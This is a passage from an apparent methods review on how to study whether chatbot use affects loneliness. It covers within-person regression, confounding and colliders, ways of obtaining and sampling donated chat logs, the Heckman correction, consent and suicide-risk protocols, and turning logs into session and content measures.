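Fixed-effects regression goes a step further and discards the between-person comparison altogether. Sommet and Lipps (2024), in *A Primer on Fixed-Effects and Fixed-Effects Panel Modeling*, explain two ways to do it. A researcher can give each person their own starting level, using a yes-or-no variable for each person, or subtract each person's average from both their use and their loneliness:

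yᵢₜ − ȳᵢ = β₂(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + (εᵢₜ − ε̄ᵢ)

Both give the same slope, −0.05 in the example. Researchers can also add a term for each date, which removes the influence of anything that affects everyone alike that day, such as a public holiday. The drawback of fixed effects is that people whose use never varies contribute nothing to the slope, and researchers cannot estimate the effect of shyness itself. They can still test whether the slope differs between shy and outgoing people.

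Researchers often get this wrong. If they put xᵢₜ into a multilevel regression without the person's average, they are assuming that people's usual loneliness is unrelated to their usual use, but selection may make the two related. *On ignoring the random effects assumption in multilevel models* reviewed 204 articles from organisational science and applied psychology and found that only 106 dealt with this assumption properly.

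The distinction also matters in real logs. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* found that people had lost more interest in things when they used fewer apps than usual for them. People who used fewer apps than others had lost less interest, but this association was not significant. A clinician therefore shouldn't worry about a patient merely because they use fewer apps than other patients, though the study isn't good evidence that the association truly reverses.

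### What bad days do to the estimate

The within slope of −0.05 was correct only because nothing else happened on the days with more use. Now keep the true effect at −0.05 a minute, but suppose that a bad day adds 1 point to loneliness directly and also leads people to spend 10 more minutes with the chatbot. On a bad day, Ben uses it for 40 minutes. The bad day adds 1 point, the extra use takes off 0.5, and his loneliness rises from 4 to 4.5. Comparing his bad days with his ordinary ones gives

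(4.5 − 4) ÷ (40 − 30) = +0.05.

The estimate is the right size but has the wrong sign, so a researcher would conclude that the chatbot makes Ben lonelier when it is helping him. Fixed effects don't correct this, because the analysis already compares Ben with himself. Adding more people and more days would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct its sign.

If a bad day adds b points directly and m minutes of use, the comparison gives −0.05 + b/m. If b were 0.5 instead of 1, the result would be zero, so a study could just as easily find no association when use has a real benefit.

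The cure, if the researcher knows which days were bad, is to compare like with like.

| Ben's loneliness | 30 minutes of use | 40 minutes of use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bad day | 5 | 4.5 |

Each row gives −0.05 a minute. The misleading estimate came from comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one. Comparing within rows only works if all four kinds of day occur. If Ben always uses the chatbot for 40 minutes on bad days and 30 on ordinary ones, two cells are empty and no statistical method can fill them from his data alone. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, which means that each amount of use must have some chance of occurring in every circumstance that matters.

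In *Proximal Causal Inference for Time Series from N-of-1 Mobile Device Data*, Cui, Fowler and colleagues (2026) dealt with this kind of confounding in a smartphone study of people with bipolar disorder. An earlier analysis, which assumed no unmeasured confounding, had found that texting affected one participant's negative mood. But worsening symptoms could change both how much someone texts and how they feel. Cui and colleagues used past mood and future texting as stand-ins for the unmeasured symptoms. Tomorrow's texting can't affect today's mood, so if the two are still associated after adjusting for today's texting and the other measured factors, something else must connect them. When they corrected for this confounding, the apparent effect of texting weakened.

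This method is clever, but it would be risky with chatbots. It requires that future use be related to today's feelings only through the hidden factor and the measured factors. That requirement fails if feeling lonely tonight leads Ruth to use the chatbot tomorrow, which is one of the main explanations a study needs to test.

### Reverse causation and slow effects

Comparing each person with themselves removes the influence of stable traits such as shyness, even unmeasured ones. Yu and Finkel (2026) stress that fixed effects models assume unobserved confounders stay constant over time. The effects of a trait must also stay constant. Ruth lives alone for the whole two months, but this may affect her much more in the week of Christmas. In a study lasting years, fewer things about her would stay the same.

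Reverse causation also remains possible. If loneliness in the afternoon leads to longer sessions in the evening, daily totals will show more use on lonelier days whether or not the chatbot affects loneliness. Researchers often use random-intercept models to separate the two directions, but these models also depend on measuring whatever varies from day to day and affects both loneliness and use.

Slow effects have the opposite problem, because the analysis largely removes them. Imagine that each session makes Ruth feel better that night, but the habit raises her usual loneliness by 1 point over a year as she sees less of her friends. In a two-month study, her usual level rises by about a sixth of a point. Most of that goes into her personal average, which the analysis subtracts, so the within-person slope shows only the nightly benefit. Proving that the nightly benefit is causal wouldn't reveal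 the habit's long-term effect either. Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025) found in *Experiments in Daily Life* that causal effects within a person do not always translate into differences between people.

### Whether the comparison is still worth making

Rohrer and Murayama argue that psychologists have treated moving from between-person to within-person data as if it were moving from correlation to causation. An experiment that assigns different people to different conditions can estimate an average effect from one measurement per person, so within-person data aren't necessary for a causal claim. They also aren't sufficient, because confounders that change over time can still bias the estimate.

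An example in their paper shows why even adjusting for earlier feelings may not be enough. A party makes someone talkative at once, but the warm feeling of having seen old friends may build over several days. Adjusting for happiness on the day of the party won't remove the party's influence on happiness the next day. Ruth's quarrel could work the same way. She turns to the chatbot tonight because of it, and becomes lonelier on Thursday when her sister doesn't ring. Adjusting for tonight's loneliness rating won't remove the quarrel's influence on Thursday's, because she hasn't yet felt that added loneliness when she gives tonight's rating.

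Sommet and Lipps accept these limits but still recommend fixed effects. Stable confounders, time-varying confounders and reverse causation can all bias a one-off survey. Fixed effects remove only the first, but Sommet and Lipps say this solves "arguably the bigger half of the problem". They also suggest judging causal evidence as more or less plausible rather than as valid or invalid, and they rank fixed effects above an ordinary regression and below a study of an outside event that changes people's behaviour.

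The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Rohrer and Murayama call within-person data "tremendously helpful" and expect them often to give less biased answers than a single survey. How much less biased they are for chatbots depends on whether stable traits cause more of the confounding than things that change from day to day. In a study of income or education, they may well do so. But people often open a companion chatbot because they feel lonely at that moment, and once a researcher has removed each person's usual use, the remaining variation comes largely from the sort of day they are having. A within-person estimate for emotional conversations could therefore be badly confounded, while one for help with spreadsheets, which depends more on deadlines than on feelings, might be fairly trustworthy. Randomising chatbot use would remove this problem in both cases. Without randomisation,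 the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the study recorded what else happened that day.

### Recording the bad days

Researchers can get some of that record from what people write. Keith and colleagues review studies that measured confounders from text, including one on exercise and mood that used entries in a mood-logging app to identify what triggered people's moods. Other researchers have used classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples, to estimate people's mental states from their posts. The text must be written before the treatment. For example, researchers could use a lunchtime message from Ruth about a sleepless night to adjust for tiredness when estimating the effect of her evening session.

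Adjusting for what she types during the evening session, however, biases the comparison, because whether a quarrel appears in the log depends partly on whether she used the chatbot. Among the evenings with no quarrel in the log, those with a chatbot session would mostly be peaceful, while those without one would include every evening when she quarrelled and stayed off the chatbot. The chatbot evenings would therefore look less lonely even if the chatbot had no effect.

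The evening's text is more useful for studying whether one kind of reply helps more than another, because the user writes the first message of each session before seeing any reply. The study that compared a chatbot with journaling took advantage of this. Participants in the two groups did not differ before the chatbot had written anything, so its replies were the likely source of the difference in happiness. Researchers could likewise compare sympathetic and practical replies to opening messages that sound equally upset, though the people who wrote them may not be equally upset.

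If a study compares evenings with and without the chatbot, the prompts should ask about bad news, illness and cancelled plans as well as arguments. They should also ask roughly when each event happened, because a quarrel at 17:45 could have caused the 18:30 session, but one at 20:00 couldn't. Answers to the prompts and classifier labels are both sometimes wrong, and adjusting for a badly measured quarrel removes only part of its influence.

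Studies will always leave some causes unmeasured. The E-value can help judge how much this matters. It is how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both chatbot use and the outcome to explain away the result. If an ordinary quarrel could plausibly be associated that strongly with both, the result is weak evidence that chatbot use affects the outcome. The Association for Psychological Science's *Nine Practical Guides to Support Your Research in 2026* lists a tutorial on the E-value.

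### Adjusting for too much

Some variables in the record will be consequences of chatbot use, so adjusting for everything is not a safe way to avoid missing confounders. Adjusting for a consequence can hide a real effect or create a false one. For example, if chatbot use affects loneliness by changing how much time people spend with friends, adjusting for that time can hide the effect.

False effects are harder to spot. Suppose that, over 100 evenings, Ruth has a long session on 50 and a quarrel on 20, and that the two are unrelated. She goes to bed late after either, and never otherwise, which makes 60 late nights. Of the 50 late nights with a long session, 10 also had a quarrel. The other 10 late nights all had a quarrel. A researcher who looks only at late nights will find quarrels on 20% of the evenings with a long session and 100% of those without, and may well conclude that the chatbot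 protects Ruth from loneliness. Statisticians call bedtime a collider here, because the arrows from two causes meet at it in a causal diagram.

The 15:00 loneliness rating can both confound the effect of later chatbot use and result from earlier use. To estimate the effect of the evening session, researchers should adjust for the rating, because it comes earlier and may have led to the session. If they want the effect of the whole day's use, adjusting for the rating can remove part of the midday session's effect, because that session may already have changed the rating, but leaving the rating out lets it confound the effect of the evening session. *Evaluating the impact of longitudinal treatment strategies* (2026) reserves the term "time-varying confounding" for this situation, where earlier treatment affects a later confounder.

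Marginal structural models adjust for afternoon loneliness by weighting the evenings instead of adding the rating to the regression. Researchers estimate how likely Ruth was to use the chatbot each evening, given everything recorded up to then. They give more weight to evenings when she did something unlikely, such as not opening the chatbot after being lonely at three o'clock. After weighting, afternoon loneliness no longer predicts evening use, and the effect of the midday session stays in the estimate. Rohrer and Murayama think psychologists have overlooked these models. The weights can't account for anything that wasn't recorded, such as a quarrel nobody asked Ruth about.

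## Obtaining chat logs, and who agrees to share them

Conversations missing from a chat log can distort a within-person comparison as much as unrecorded quarrels can. Researchers have five main ways to get chat logs, and each misses different conversations.

| Route | What it records | What it misses | Does it run alongside the prompts? | Do people know while they chat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export from the participant's account | Both sides of saved conversations, with times | Deleted and temporary chats, other services | It covers the same weeks but arrives later | Not if researchers ask afterwards |
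| Browser extension | Chatbot pages opened in one browser | Phone apps, other browsers | Yes | Yes |
| Keyboard or device monitor | Typed text in many apps | Replies, voice, use in a browser | Yes | Often |
| Research chat interface | Everything said on that interface | Everything said elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Company's internal data | All use of that company's service, while the company keeps it | Other companies' services | Yes, if the company cooperates | Not necessarily |

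Some researchers also buy logs. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from Measure Protocol, a data company that pays people who opt in. The histories came without names, so researchers who also wanted to send these people self-report prompts would need the company's help.

### Exports from the participant's own account

ChatGPT users with a free or paid personal account can request their history from the settings menu or a privacy portal. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for a request made in settings expires after 24 hours. People with Business, Enterprise or Healthcare accounts can't export their own data, so a study that relies on exports will miss much workplace use.

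An export can't recover deleted chats. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that temporary chats never appear in the history unless the user saves them, although the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. These gaps are probably not random, because people have more reason to hide a conversation about their marriage than one about a spreadsheet. The conversations that matter most for loneliness may therefore be the most likely to go missing. An export will also include anything a partner or child typed into the account.

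Conversations on other AI services are probably a larger gap in the logs. In Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 76.5% of 408 people who had donated ChatGPT histories also used another AI service more than once a month. The simplest remedy is to ask participants in each self-report whether they have used any other chatbot, or a temporary chat, since the previous self-report.

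People in the European Union also have a legal right to their data under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used this right to build InVivoGPT, a collection of 138,231 conversations from 300 people between December 2022 and January 2026. But half of the donors lived in the United States, so the method seems to depend as much on OpenAI offering exports everywhere as on European law.

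That law may change. The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend several EU digital laws, would let companies refuse, delay or charge for a request that is not exclusively about data protection, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). A request made to donate a chat log for research could fall into that category. Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025) argues that the proposal restricts a tool researchers rely on. An official opinion summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard recommends that any refusal depend on abusive intent, which would probably protect most donors. In June 2026, La villa numeris expected the proposal to be adopted by the end of the year (*GDPR*, 2026). Researchers planning a study in Europe should check the current text and have participants try the export during a pilot.

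Exports suit a study that prompts people for self-reports because each message is timestamped, so researchers can ask for the export after a month of prompts. They should analyze individual messages rather than whole conversations, which can span long gaps. The average conversation in InVivoGPT lasted 16.6 hours but had only six turns (each a message and its reply), presumably because people come back to old threads.

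### Recording conversations as they happen

A browser extension collects data during the study, so it doesn't depend on what people have kept. In one study, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University pay people $10 to keep a Chrome extension installed for ten days. It records their browsing and copies the pages they open on Google, ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers tell people not to install it on a shared device, since it would record the other users too. The extension would also miss conversations on a phone, so someone who uses ChatGPT only there would appear not to use it.

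Keyboard monitors work on phones. Two studies used data from Aura, an app that parents pay for and install on their children's devices. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 6,488 children and teenagers aged 4 to 17. About a third (31.9%) had used a generative AI app, including half of those aged 15 to 17. The median user spent about 11 seconds (0.18 minutes) a day on these apps, but the mean was 2.37 minutes and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours.

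Those times are probably too low, because the monitor mainly detected active typing and would have missed much of the time spent reading replies. It also did not capture voice conversations or chatbots opened in a browser. The skew is more reliable than the median. If most young people hardly use chatbots and a few use them for hours, a study of heavy use has to recruit heavy users deliberately.

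*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) examined what 3,363 young Aura users typed to chatbots. The researchers grouped together everything one person typed into one app on one day, which gave them 42,355 entries. Most entries (62%) involved using the chatbot as a tool. Only 3% involved seeking support for feelings such as sadness or anxiety, though 12% of the young people did so at least once. The researchers could not see the chatbots' replies. They also could not tell a day without chatbots from a day when the child had switched the Aura keyboard off, which is a serious problem for comparing the two kinds of day. Eight users were listed as one year old, so some parents had probably entered the wrong birth year or shared the device.

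The first Aura paper describes its approach as removing self-selection bias. The approach removes the decision about whether to donate chat logs, but the parents still selected themselves by choosing to buy a monitoring app. Children who know their parents can see their activity may also have some conversations on another device.

A research chat interface records both sides of every conversation, and researchers can add mood questions or randomise how the chatbot replies. The best-known data collected this way is WildChat, a public set of conversations with chatbots hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), users consented twice to the release of their conversations and were probably more technical than average. Karnam and colleagues counted 2.6 million users, of whom nearly 95% had a single conversation and only 837 had at least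 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. An interface like this is of little use for studying habits unless researchers recruit people who will keep using it.

Companies have the most complete records of their own services, but outsiders can't check what they publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the computer scientist Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent reports from two AI companies don't mention erotic or pornographic conversations.

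Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets to give an independent picture of chatbot use. It covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models. This breadth is useful for describing what people do with chatbots, but an average of about five conversations per person is far too few to study changes within a person. InVivoGPT has about 461 per person.

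### Whether being watched changes what people type

*ShareChat* (2025) argues that people may change their behaviour when they know researchers are watching. Karnam and colleagues make the same objection to WildChat, and compared their 300 donors with 300 of its most active users. The donors had more than twice as many turns per conversation (6.0 against 2.6) and were active for about twice as long (714 days against 333). But WildChat was a different product with different users, so this comparison doesn't show that being watched made people more guarded.

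ShareChat avoids the problem by collecting conversations that users had already made public through share links. This introduces a different bias, because few people publicly share personal conversations, such as one they had after a break-up.

Exports allow a better test because they normally include months of messages from before the participant joined the study. Researchers can check whether people wrote less often, or about less personal matters, after enrolling. If they did, waiting until after the last self-report prompt to ask for the log might help, but some people will refuse after the researchers have already paid for a month of their answers.

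### Who donates

Most people who could donate their logs don't. Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier study of experienced workers on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, in which 767 of 2,884 eligible weekly ChatGPT users (27%) completed the study and donated their histories. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those managed to, or about 27% overall. People who trusted researchers were more likely to be willing and to finish.

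Helping people export their logs may therefore be as valuable as persuading them to share. De Schipper recounts that 15 students at Utrecht University donated their ChatGPT logs with a research assistant beside them. The process took 30 to 60 minutes, and he considers the assistant's presence crucial. The university also promised in writing never to make the researchers hand over the data for fraud or plagiarism cases.

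When Sehgal and colleagues later asked the 767 donors for a second set of records, 425 agreed. Those who agreed had used ChatGPT almost exactly as often as those who declined (a median of 0.252 conversations a day against 0.259). This is reassuring about the second request, but it is not evidence about the 2,117 people who never gave a chat log.

The Character.AI study provides better evidence about donors, because everyone took the same survey before some shared their logs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have since retitled it *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026. They paid participants $4 for the survey and another $20 for chat logs. Of the 1,131 people who completed the survey, 237 (21%) donated logs, which contained 464,687 messages. An earlier version of the paper counted 244 donors.

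The supplement to the published paper includes a logistic regression that predicts who donated. These are its clearest results:

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Odds of donating, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| More intense chatbot use | −0.57 | × 0.57 |
| More willing to disclose personal matters | 0.38 | × 1.46 |
| Longer history with Character.AI | 0.25 | × 1.28 |
| Single | 0.40 | × 1.49 |
| Higher well-being | −0.19 | × 0.83 |

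The supplement is inconsistent about whether heavy users donated more or less. The table and its caption show that more intense users donated less, but the text below cites the same table and reports that donors used chatbots more intensely. The table is probably right, because its estimate, confidence interval (−0.75 to −0.38) and caption all agree. The text might instead describe a simple comparison of averages. Heavy users may also disclose more, so donors could be heavier users on average even if, among people equally willing to disclose, heavier users donated less.

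Compared with typical users, the donors were more often single, had lower well-being and were more willing to confide in a chatbot. Their logs probably contain more distress than the average user's.

Donors also chose which chats to share, and not all of those chats were usable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, a companion app, and kept 145 after removing very short chats and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. Letting people choose their chats is a particular problem in studies that also prompt them for self-reports. If Ruth holds back the conversations from her worst nights, it will look as if she didn't use a chatbot on those nights, and comparing her own nights with one another won't correct this.

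### What the Character.AI study found about well-being

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions, one of them about loneliness. Among equally intense users, all three measures of companionship were linked to lower well-being. The coefficient was −0.48 for people's stated main purpose, −0.32 for their descriptions of their chatbots and −0.27 for the share of companionship sessions in their donated logs.

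Other findings depended on the measure. Companionship was significantly more strongly associated with low well-being among intense users when people named it as their main purpose, but not when the researchers used the descriptions or the logs. For self-disclosure, the difference was also significant with main purpose but not with the descriptions.

More intense use overall was associated with higher well-being in both survey-based models (0.27 and 0.29), but not in the model based on chat logs (−0.08). The smaller chat-log sample is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because the confidence interval for that estimate (−0.27 to 0.12) excludes both survey-based estimates. People who donated their logs may differ from other users in how intensity relates to well-being, or the difference may come from measuring companionship differently. The researchers tried to correct for who donated,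 but the correction may not have worked.

### The Heckman correction

The economist James Heckman devised a method for samples in which people select themselves. It uses two equations. One describes how inclined person i is to donate:

dᵢ = γzᵢ + vᵢ

Here zᵢ stands for characteristics known for everyone, such as age, γ for their weights, and vᵢ for everything unmeasured that affects donating, such as how private the person is. The person donates if dᵢ is above zero. The other equation describes well-being:

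yᵢ = βxᵢ + eᵢ

Because xᵢ includes the measures taken from the log, researchers can use this equation only for donors. This is a problem when vᵢ and eᵢ are correlated. For example, a recent crisis might make someone both unhappier and more eager to have a researcher read their chats.

The correction has three steps:

1. Using everyone, donors and non-donors, estimate each person's probability of donating from zᵢ.
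2. For each donor, calculate λᵢ = φ(γzᵢ) ÷ Φ(γzᵢ), where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. Φ(γzᵢ) is the probability from the first step.
3. Add λᵢ to the well-being equation as another variable and estimate it among the donors.

λᵢ is the average value of the unmeasured factors, vᵢ, among people with those characteristics who did donate. Someone with a 10% chance of donating who donates anyway probably had an unusually strong unmeasured reason, and their λ is 1.75. For someone with a 40% chance it is 0.97. If the coefficient on λ turned out to be −0.5, these unmeasured reasons would lower the expected well-being of the first donor by about 0.88 points and of the second by 0.48. Including λ stops the regression from attributing that difference to chatbot use.

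The method assumes that vᵢ and eᵢ follow a joint normal distribution, which researchers can't fully check. In practice it also needs at least one variable that affects whether people donate but has no direct effect on well-being. Without one, λ is a curved function only of variables already in the well-being equation. The correction then depends entirely on the shape of that curve, and a small departure from normality can change the answer.

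Zhang and colleagues' correction lacks such a variable. They predicted donation from age, gender, relationship status and time on Character.AI, all of which also appear in their main chat-log model of well-being. They left out intensity and self-disclosure, although both strongly predicted donation in the supplement's other regression. The correction is therefore weak, and the −0.27 for companionship in the logs is best read as applying only to these 237 donors. The link between companionship use and lower well-being is still credible, because the two survey measures cover all 1,131 people and agree.

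A new study could create the missing variable by randomising the payment, offering some people $10 for their log and others $40. The amount offered should affect who donates, but the extra $30 is unlikely to affect how lonely someone is a month later. Researchers should also ask everyone the main questions before requesting the log, as Zhang and colleagues did, so they can at least describe the people who refuse.

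### Consent, redaction and other people's secrets

Participants in a paired study need to know that researchers will match what they typed to how they felt, hour by hour, so the consent form can't be vague. When Sehgal and colleagues recontacted their donors, the form said the researchers might use a coded identifier to connect responses to "prior research records", but it didn't name the ChatGPT histories. An ethics board approved this, but some donors might have been surprised.

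The Aura studies did not obtain individual consent. Parents had accepted terms allowing research on de-identified data, and an ethics board waived the remaining consent requirements. Several of the researchers worked for Aura. A paired study of teenagers would need both the parents' permission and the teenagers' own agreement, because it has to contact the teenagers several times a day.

A participant can consent to share her own information but not her sister's, and the log may mention her sister's divorce or drinking. Software can replace names, addresses and phone numbers, but "my sister who runs the bakery" could still identify the sister to people in her town. Zhao, Magu and colleagues warn that no automated method catches every such clue, and recommend restricting access to logs even after they are de-identified.

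It is safest to remove private data before it leaves the participant's computer. Port, the tool used in Utrecht, extracts the relevant data in the browser, shows it to the student, and sends nothing until the student clicks to share it. Zhang and colleagues' extension let people redact their chats before uploading them. Dona, a tool for donating conversations between people, removes all the text and keeps only details such as times and message lengths. Those details would be enough to study when people use a chatbot, but not what they discuss with it, such as a quarrel.

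Redaction should show where messages were removed. If the tool replaces a deleted message with a timestamped blank, the researchers still know that Ruth was using the chatbot at 18:40. CANDOR, the system that Zhao, Magu and colleagues built, records which types of data and which dates each participant chose to share, so researchers can tell withheld data from data that never existed.

Some people worry about sharing their chat logs even with strong privacy protection. For *AI-Wrapped* (2026), Fang, Karny and colleagues offered people a report on their year of chatbot use, like Spotify's annual summaries. They removed personal details, let people delete anything beforehand and kept only the resulting analysis. The 82 US adults who took part shared 48,495 conversations, but participants still worried about being judged.

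AI-Wrapped's strong privacy protections limited what the study could measure. The researchers summarised each person's whole year, so nobody could match the results to a particular evening. The analysis also listed three "red flags" for every participant, so the 73% flagged for over-reliance on AI isn't a rate of problematic use.

### When a log shows a risk of suicide

Any large collection of personal chats is likely to include some from people who have thought about killing themselves. In the Character.AI logs, suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the conversations in which people disclosed the most. A research team needs a plan for this before it recruits anyone.

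The main difficulty is timing, because a team that relies on exported chats may first read a message weeks after the person wrote it. The consent form should say plainly that nobody is reading the chats as they happen, and give the number of a crisis line. Otherwise a participant may assume that someone will notice a crisis and call.

When a log arrives, the team should screen it within a day or two and give any worrying passage to a clinician. Software can flag passages but shouldn't decide which ones need a response, since about 31% of the Character.AI sessions included dark role-play and a character's death threat can look much like a user's. If a worrying message is from last week, the team should contact the participant directly. If it is from two years ago, sending information about where to get help may be enough. For teenagers, the plan also has to cover whom to tell, because the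 log might describe abuse by a parent.

This duty conflicts with full anonymity, because the team cannot phone a participant whose name it has deleted. A reasonable compromise is to store names separately and let one authorised person look them up in an emergency. If the text never leaves the participant's device, the donation tool can search for signs of danger and show crisis information. The team should record every contact it makes, since a call from a clinician may well change how lonely the person feels that week.

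## Turning logs into measures of use

A donated chat log is a list of timestamped messages, but researchers need a measure such as "minutes of personal conversation between Ruth's 15:00 and 21:00 ratings". Turning the log into that measure takes a series of small decisions, several of which can change the result.

### From messages to sessions

Time zones are the easiest thing to get wrong. A ChatGPT export stores each time as a count of seconds in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is an hour behind British clocks in summer. If Ruth lives in Leeds and the researcher forgets to convert, her 18:30 session appears at 17:30, before the 17:45 quarrel that probably led to it. The app that sends the self-report prompts should therefore record the phone's time zone with every answer. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, converted every log to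 Amsterdam time, which works if nearly everyone lives there and nobody travels.

Researchers then need to group the messages into sessions, since a saved conversation can span days. They usually start a new session after a set period without messages. Suppose Ruth sends seven messages one evening, at 19:00, 19:04, 19:16, 19:21, 19:45, 19:50 and 20:35.

| Rule | Sessions | Total time from first to last message |
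|---|---|---|
| New session after a 10-minute gap | 4 | 14 minutes |
| New session after a 30-minute gap | 2 | 50 minutes |

Voncken used a 30-minute cutoff, but a 10-minute one would be just as easy to defend. Ruth might have been reading a long reply or cooking dinner during the 12-minute gap after 19:04, and the log doesn't show which. Researchers should choose a cutoff before they look at the mood ratings, then repeat the analysis with a different one.

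*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, estimated duration differently. It counted the time from each message to the next if the next came within a minute, and 15 seconds otherwise. If each reply reaches Ruth 10 seconds after she writes, her seven messages count for 10 seconds each and the replies for 15 each, so her evening comes to just under three minutes.

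When the researchers compared their rule with the total length of the audio clips in voice conversations, the rule tended to underestimate how long the conversations lasted. It also leaves out most of the time someone spends composing a long message. Ten minutes spent writing about a divorce would count as seconds, so the rule may underestimate the length of the conversations that matter most for loneliness.

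### Merging chatbots and matching sessions to prompts

If a participant donates logs from several chatbots, the researcher should convert them to the same columns (person, service, time, sender and text) and sort them by time before applying the gap rule. Otherwise, someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude halfway through a problem will seem to have had two sessions. The donation tool in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) accepts histories from either service. If someone uses a chatbot but doesn't donate its logs, their time on it should count as missing data, not as zero minutes.

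The researcher then assigns each session to the interval between two answered prompts. Ruth's 12:40 session falls between her 10:00 and 15:00 answers. If a session runs from 14:50 to 15:20 and she answers a prompt at 15:05, the first 15 minutes could have affected that rating but the last 15 could not. The researcher should therefore split the session at the time she answered, not the time the phone sent the prompt.

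The intervals also differ in length. Ruth's overnight interval lasts 13 hours and her morning one lasts five, so the analysis has to account for her having more time to use the chatbot overnight. It should also include the time between the end of the session and the rating, since a conversation that finished at 20:55 may affect a 21:00 rating more than one that finished at 16:00.

### Why minutes are not enough

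Even a perfect measure of minutes would not distinguish Ruth's work email from her account of the quarrel. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) found that people with more symptoms of depression had about as many conversations as people with fewer (a median of 101 against 106), but talked about different things.

Phang and colleagues found that total time spent using the chatbot predicted emotional conversation better than anything else they examined. But a study of loneliness should also code at least four features of the content: the topic, how much the user discloses, whether they treat the chatbot as a companion, and how warm or flattering the chatbot is.

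Most researchers now have a language model do this coding. Sehgal and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to choose one of 40 topics for each conversation. It scored disclosure from 1 (nothing personal) to 5 (such as a specific diagnosis or a deep personal struggle). It scored flattery by rating eight statements, including one about whether the assistant seemed eager to please.

User messages and chatbot messages need separate codes because they can be quite different. In the logs that Karnam and colleagues collected, users treated ChatGPT as humanlike in 22.5% of their messages, while ChatGPT presented itself as humanlike in 47.1% of its messages.

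Topic labels also depend on how much text the model is given. Sehgal and colleagues cut the users' side of each conversation to 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, before labeling its topic. If they kept the beginning, a conversation that moved from a recipe to the user's divorce would probably be labeled as cooking. A study with several prompts a day should label each session or message, because a single label for a thread that ran from Monday to Thursday doesn't show on which evening the user discussed something personal.

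### OpenAI and MIT's emotional classifiers

Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, each a language model prompted to answer a question with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five broad classifiers checked the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence. The other 20 checked for something more specific, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. These ran only if a related broad classifier had returned "yes", which saved a lot of computing but meant that they never checked conversations the broad classifiers had missed.

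The researchers applied the classifiers to conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak and hear spoken replies. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations.

Published counts of the conversations differ. An early version of the paper by Phang and colleagues gives over 4 million in its abstract but over 3 million in its introduction. The later version gives over 3 million in both places, so that is the figure to use, although an MIT page listing the paper still has the old one. OpenAI's summary gives "nearly 40 million" interactions, which probably refers to the roughly 36 million classifications, since each conversation went through several classifiers.

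Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did. The researchers then examined about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered them in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Everyone in this group was a heavy voice user, so emotional conversation is probably even rarer among ordinary users, which is another reason to recruit heavy users deliberately.

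The survey was an 11-question pop-up on the ChatGPT website in November 2024. It drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users answered much like the other respondents. They were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The pop-up appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed people who talked to ChatGPT solely on their phones.

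To check the labels, Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples and compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the labels reflect real emotional use on average, but the survey comparison could give the same result even if the classifiers missed half of all emotional conversations. The researchers treat the labels as descriptions of broad patterns, not as precise accounts of individual conversations.

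Classifiers can also wrongly flag long conversations more often than short ones. In the randomised trial that used the same classifiers, the researchers checked each message separately and counted a conversation as positive if any message was. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations (1 − 0.99⁵) and 63% of hundred-message ones (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Heavy users have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't.

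Phang and colleagues' correction asks how likely a random draw of K messages would be to include a flagged one. For a conversation with N messages, m of them flagged, the score is

1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With one flagged message in 100 and K = 10, the score falls from 1 to 0.1. The heaviest users scored relatively lower after this correction, but the overall pattern stayed similar.

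### Donated conversations and a depression questionnaire

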